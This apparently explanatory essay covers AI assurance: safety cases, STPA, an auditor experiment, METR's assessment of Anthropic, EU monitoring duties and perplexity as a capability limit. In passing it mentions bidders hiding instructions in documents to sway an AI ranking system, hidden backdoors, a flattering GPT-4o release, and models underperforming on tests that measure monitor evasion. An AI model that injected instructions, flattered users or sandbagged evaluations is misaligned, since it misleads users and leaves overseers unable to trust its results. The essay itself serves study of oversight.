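| Assurance | What inspection provides | What else is needed |
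|---|---|---|
| No memory errors | A proof for every input up to a stated size | Confirmation that people run the proven version on a machine like the modelled one |
| No action outside a permitted list | A proof about the software around the model, whatever the model outputs | A check that the agent has no other route to the outside world, and a judgement that the list is safe |
| Truthful inputs | Checks of form and signature | Several sources, and evidence that one intruder couldn't alter them all |
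| No profitable abuse | A limit on what the modelled participants can gain | Current balances and market conditions, and an estimate of bribes and other outside gains |
| Advice in the user's interest | Some evidence of objectives that training left in the weights | The operator's instructions, its contracts with sponsors, and results for users |
| No collusion | Limits on the prices that each program can charge | Prices, sales and costs from every seller, for instance for a regret audit |
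| No hidden backdoor | A chance of finding one, without a guarantee | Evidence of who trained the model, on what data and by what procedure |
| An honest account of the developer's risks | Tests that outsiders can repeat on a released model | Internal records, interviews, and an evaluator free to publish unwelcome findings |

For memory safety, the outside evidence is mostly technical and fairly easy to collect. Many other assurances depend on people who may gain by supplying false evidence, so it matters who collects the evidence.

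### Operators, managers and regulators as one control system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that many accidents happen when every component meets its specification but nobody keeps the whole system within safe limits. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats operators, managers and regulators as parts of the same control system as the software. Each controls something and relies on feedback about whether that control is working.

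Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers' bills. A clerk approves each payment, a manager sets the clerk's targets, and a regulator decides which frauds companies have to report. An STPA of this arrangement has four steps:

1. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the conditions that lead to them. Here the loss is money paid for nothing, and the dangerous condition is a payment that goes ahead without evidence that anyone did the work.
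2. The analyst draws the control structure, which shows who controls whom and what feedback each controller receives.
3. For each control action, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe to take it, to leave it out, to take it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. The analyst works out why a controller might do any of these things, and turns the answers into requirements.

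The third and fourth steps might produce a table like this:

| Controller | Unsafe action | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Requests payment of a false bill | It receives the bill but no record of the job |
| Clerk | Approves the bill without checking | There are 400 requests a day |
| Manager | Sets a target for speed alone | Reports count late payments but not false ones |
| Regulator | Warns companies too late | Companies don't have to report attempted fraud |

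Someone inspecting the agent's code would find at most the first problem. The analysis suggests that the employee who ordered the work should confirm it before the agent requests payment, and that the manager's reports should count false bills.

STPA doesn't estimate how likely each failure is, and its results depend on who draws the control structure. The manager in the example might prefer an analysis that stops at the clerk. An extension called STPA-Sec covers deliberate attacks, but the analyst still has to think of who could profit from one. The method also produces requirements but doesn't show that anyone meets them.

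### Safety cases

Engineers can use a safety case to show that a system meets such requirements. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, offer a reusable template for AI, in which a case has three kinds of element:

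- A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model cannot carry out that attack".
- Evidence is anything that establishes facts bearing on the claim. It can come from tests, experts, records of use, studies of a model's internal workings, or formal proofs.
- An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

Lee and colleagues illustrate their approach with an AI system that helps a government evaluate companies' bids for public contracts. Officials could claim that the system ranks bids at least as well as they did without it. Nobody has a list of correct rankings, so the argument would have to be a comparison. As evidence, experts could judge rankings of old bids without knowing which came from the system. The officials would also need to support narrower claims, such as that a bidder can't raise its rank by hiding instructions in its documents, and that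 the system can't award a contract by itself. A containment proof could support the last of these claims.

If the main claim follows from n narrower claims, and qᵢ is the chance that claim i is false, then:

chance that the case fails ≤ q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ

Suppose the officials put the chance of an error in the containment proof at 0.1%, and the chance that a bidder can manipulate the ranking at 10%. The total is 10.1%, and a perfect proof would lower it only to 10%. Estimating the chance that each claim is wrong shows where more evidence would help most, although for AI the numbers are usually guesses.

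Lee and colleagues give several reasons why assurances about AI are harder to justify than assurances about a reactor or a railway signal. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training. There is often no agreed correct answer to test against. And an organisation that builds on another company's model may find that the supplier has changed it, which can invalidate evidence gathered before the change.

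Safety engineers also worry that a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that confirms what its writers already believed. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and 14 people died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, called the case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people responsible for the case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

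Feakins and colleagues think that safety cases for advanced AI risk the same outcome. In their view, many of these cases argue only that testers found no dangerous behaviour before release. But an aircraft is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its design, and a test flight without a crash is one small part of the argument that it is safe. They also criticise an example that attaches evidence to a claim with no argument connecting them. They want AI developers to start the safety case before training and keep it up to date until they retire the model.

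OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage of a model's life: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use the model, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. Starting the documentation during training would answer part of Feakins and colleagues' criticism. But the company that wants to release the model also writes the argument for releasing it, so how far that argument can be trusted depends largely on who checks it.

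### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to pay such a checker comes from factory pollution. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain factories to have private auditors measure their emissions every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For about half of them, picked at random, the researchers and the state's regulator changed the rules:

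- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee.
- Other teams went back to some of the factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that about 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. The researchers' own measurements showed that about 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met a limit.

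The factories they audited also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. Truthful audits therefore reduced pollution partly because the regulator was ready to act on them.

The auditors had similar skills and equipment in both groups, so their incentives explain the difference in honesty. The experiment doesn't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the factories received all four together. A second team could also repeat the auditors' measurements with the same instruments. AI evaluators often have no such instruments. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Developers publish results from alignment benchmarks,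 but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders also can't tell from a released model how quickly its developer is building the next one. This matters because AI does a growing share of AI research, and developers might eventually build new models faster than anyone can check them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied the question from inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026.

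METR's staff did the work of about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that they received data on training, computing power and the scores of unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. They did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

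METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, reports that most of the assessment team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Part of their evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

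The team guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had said its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still wait weeks for a training run, so models don't improve faster by the same factor as staff work.

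Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could also disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, but readers mostly have to take METR's word for the conclusion.

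The same access let METR compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

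The number mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Someone reading only the public report could not have seen how close the estimate was to the threshold.

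METR had found fault with Anthropic's evidence before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report, in which Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that the chance of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR found that the survey was too small and badly framed, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but because of other evidence, including its own tests.

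Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the question in the title with a flat no. METR has strong social ties to AI companies and works in a building that also hosts some of their staff. It is also small, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published its assessment, and METR has since criticised Anthropic in public, which is some evidence against the charge. Other details of the assessment support it:

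- Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion.
- One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.
- METR itself noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

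The arrangement has only some of the reforms tested in the Gujarat experiment. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent, which includes holding no shares in the company. But Anthropic chose its evaluator, and no second team has published a check of the redacted evidence. A regulator could assign evaluators and let another team see everything the first one saw. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should demand the full report.

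### Monitoring after release

Even a truthful assessment before release can become out of date. A lending contract that was safe with $300,000 in it becomes a target when its customers deposit another $100,000. Monitoring means collecting evidence about a system while people use it. If a system has been used n times without harm, and every use carries the same independent chance p of harm, the data are hard to reconcile with any p for which:

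(1 − p)ⁿ < 0.05, or roughly p > 3/n

After 3,000 harmless uses, an operator can be fairly confident that accidental harm occurs less than once in 1,000 uses. The same inference fails for attacks because an attacker may wait until there is more to steal, in which case the first 3,000 uses are no evidence about the next one.

Attackers can also hide tampering from monitoring tools by controlling the tools' inputs. In the KelpDAO theft, the altered servers gave LayerZero's monitoring tools correct answers throughout. Someone must also be ready and able to act on a warning. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because it ran the model on its own computers, whereas a developer can't recall model weights it has published.

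The European Union's AI Act makes monitoring a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. The provider has to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Where relevant, this includes how the system interacts with other AI systems, which inspecting a single program can't cover. After learning of a serious incident, the provider has 15 days to report it, or 10 if someone has died and two if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. An organisation that uses a high-risk system also has to monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months.

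These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Most high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into products that other EU safety laws cover have until 2 August 2028. The developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track and report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026.

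For high-risk systems, the Act defines a serious incident as one that causes death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. This definition doesn't cover a traveller who pays $120 too much because a chatbot favoured a sponsor, or the customers of two shops that both charge $1.92. A travel chatbot or a shop's pricing program also wouldn't normally count as high-risk. To detect such harms, someone has to compare what customers got with what they would have got otherwise, and the operator has little reason to do that unless it is liable for the difference.

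### Perplexity as a limit on AI capability

People have a reason to influence any evidence that leads to a penalty or restriction. The legal limit led auditors in Gujarat to report readings just below it. AI developers have begun to argue about a similar problem, although no limit exists yet.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The limits would need a measure, and a week earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had suggested perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

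Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The tester takes a text of N word fragments that the model has never seen. Write pᵢ for the probability that the model gave to fragment i, based on the fragments before it. Then:

loss = −(1/N) · Σᵢ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and better predictions lower perplexity towards 1. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, the level at which they began to solve open problems in mathematics.

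Limiting perplexity has an advantage over limiting the computing power that developers use. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, and a limit on perplexity would account for those gains. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers limiting perplexity for this reason.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't measure what models learn in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. Developers can also change the loss by adjusting how they train a model or format the test. And a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

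Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models illustrate the first drawback. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them alongside the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the combined benchmark index, which METR used.

| Model | Loss (lower means better prediction) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

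A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. A developer that had reached the limit could have kept improving its models from GPT-4o to something like o3 without changing the measured loss.

The objection rules out perplexity as the only measure. But according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI's leaders proposed using it with other tests and left the exact thresholds open. Kaplan also wants several measures, so the two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests.

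OpenAI's essays and Kaplan's post differ more on who would check the companies' loss figures. Each company calculates its loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' figures fall but not the figures themselves. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays proposes outside checks, whereas Kaplan's post suggests evaluators who work inside the companies. Those evaluators could confirm that a company had calculated its loss honestly, but they would have a harder time verifying another measure Kaplan proposes, a model's ability to evade monitoring, because a model that recognised the test could get a reassuring score by underperforming.
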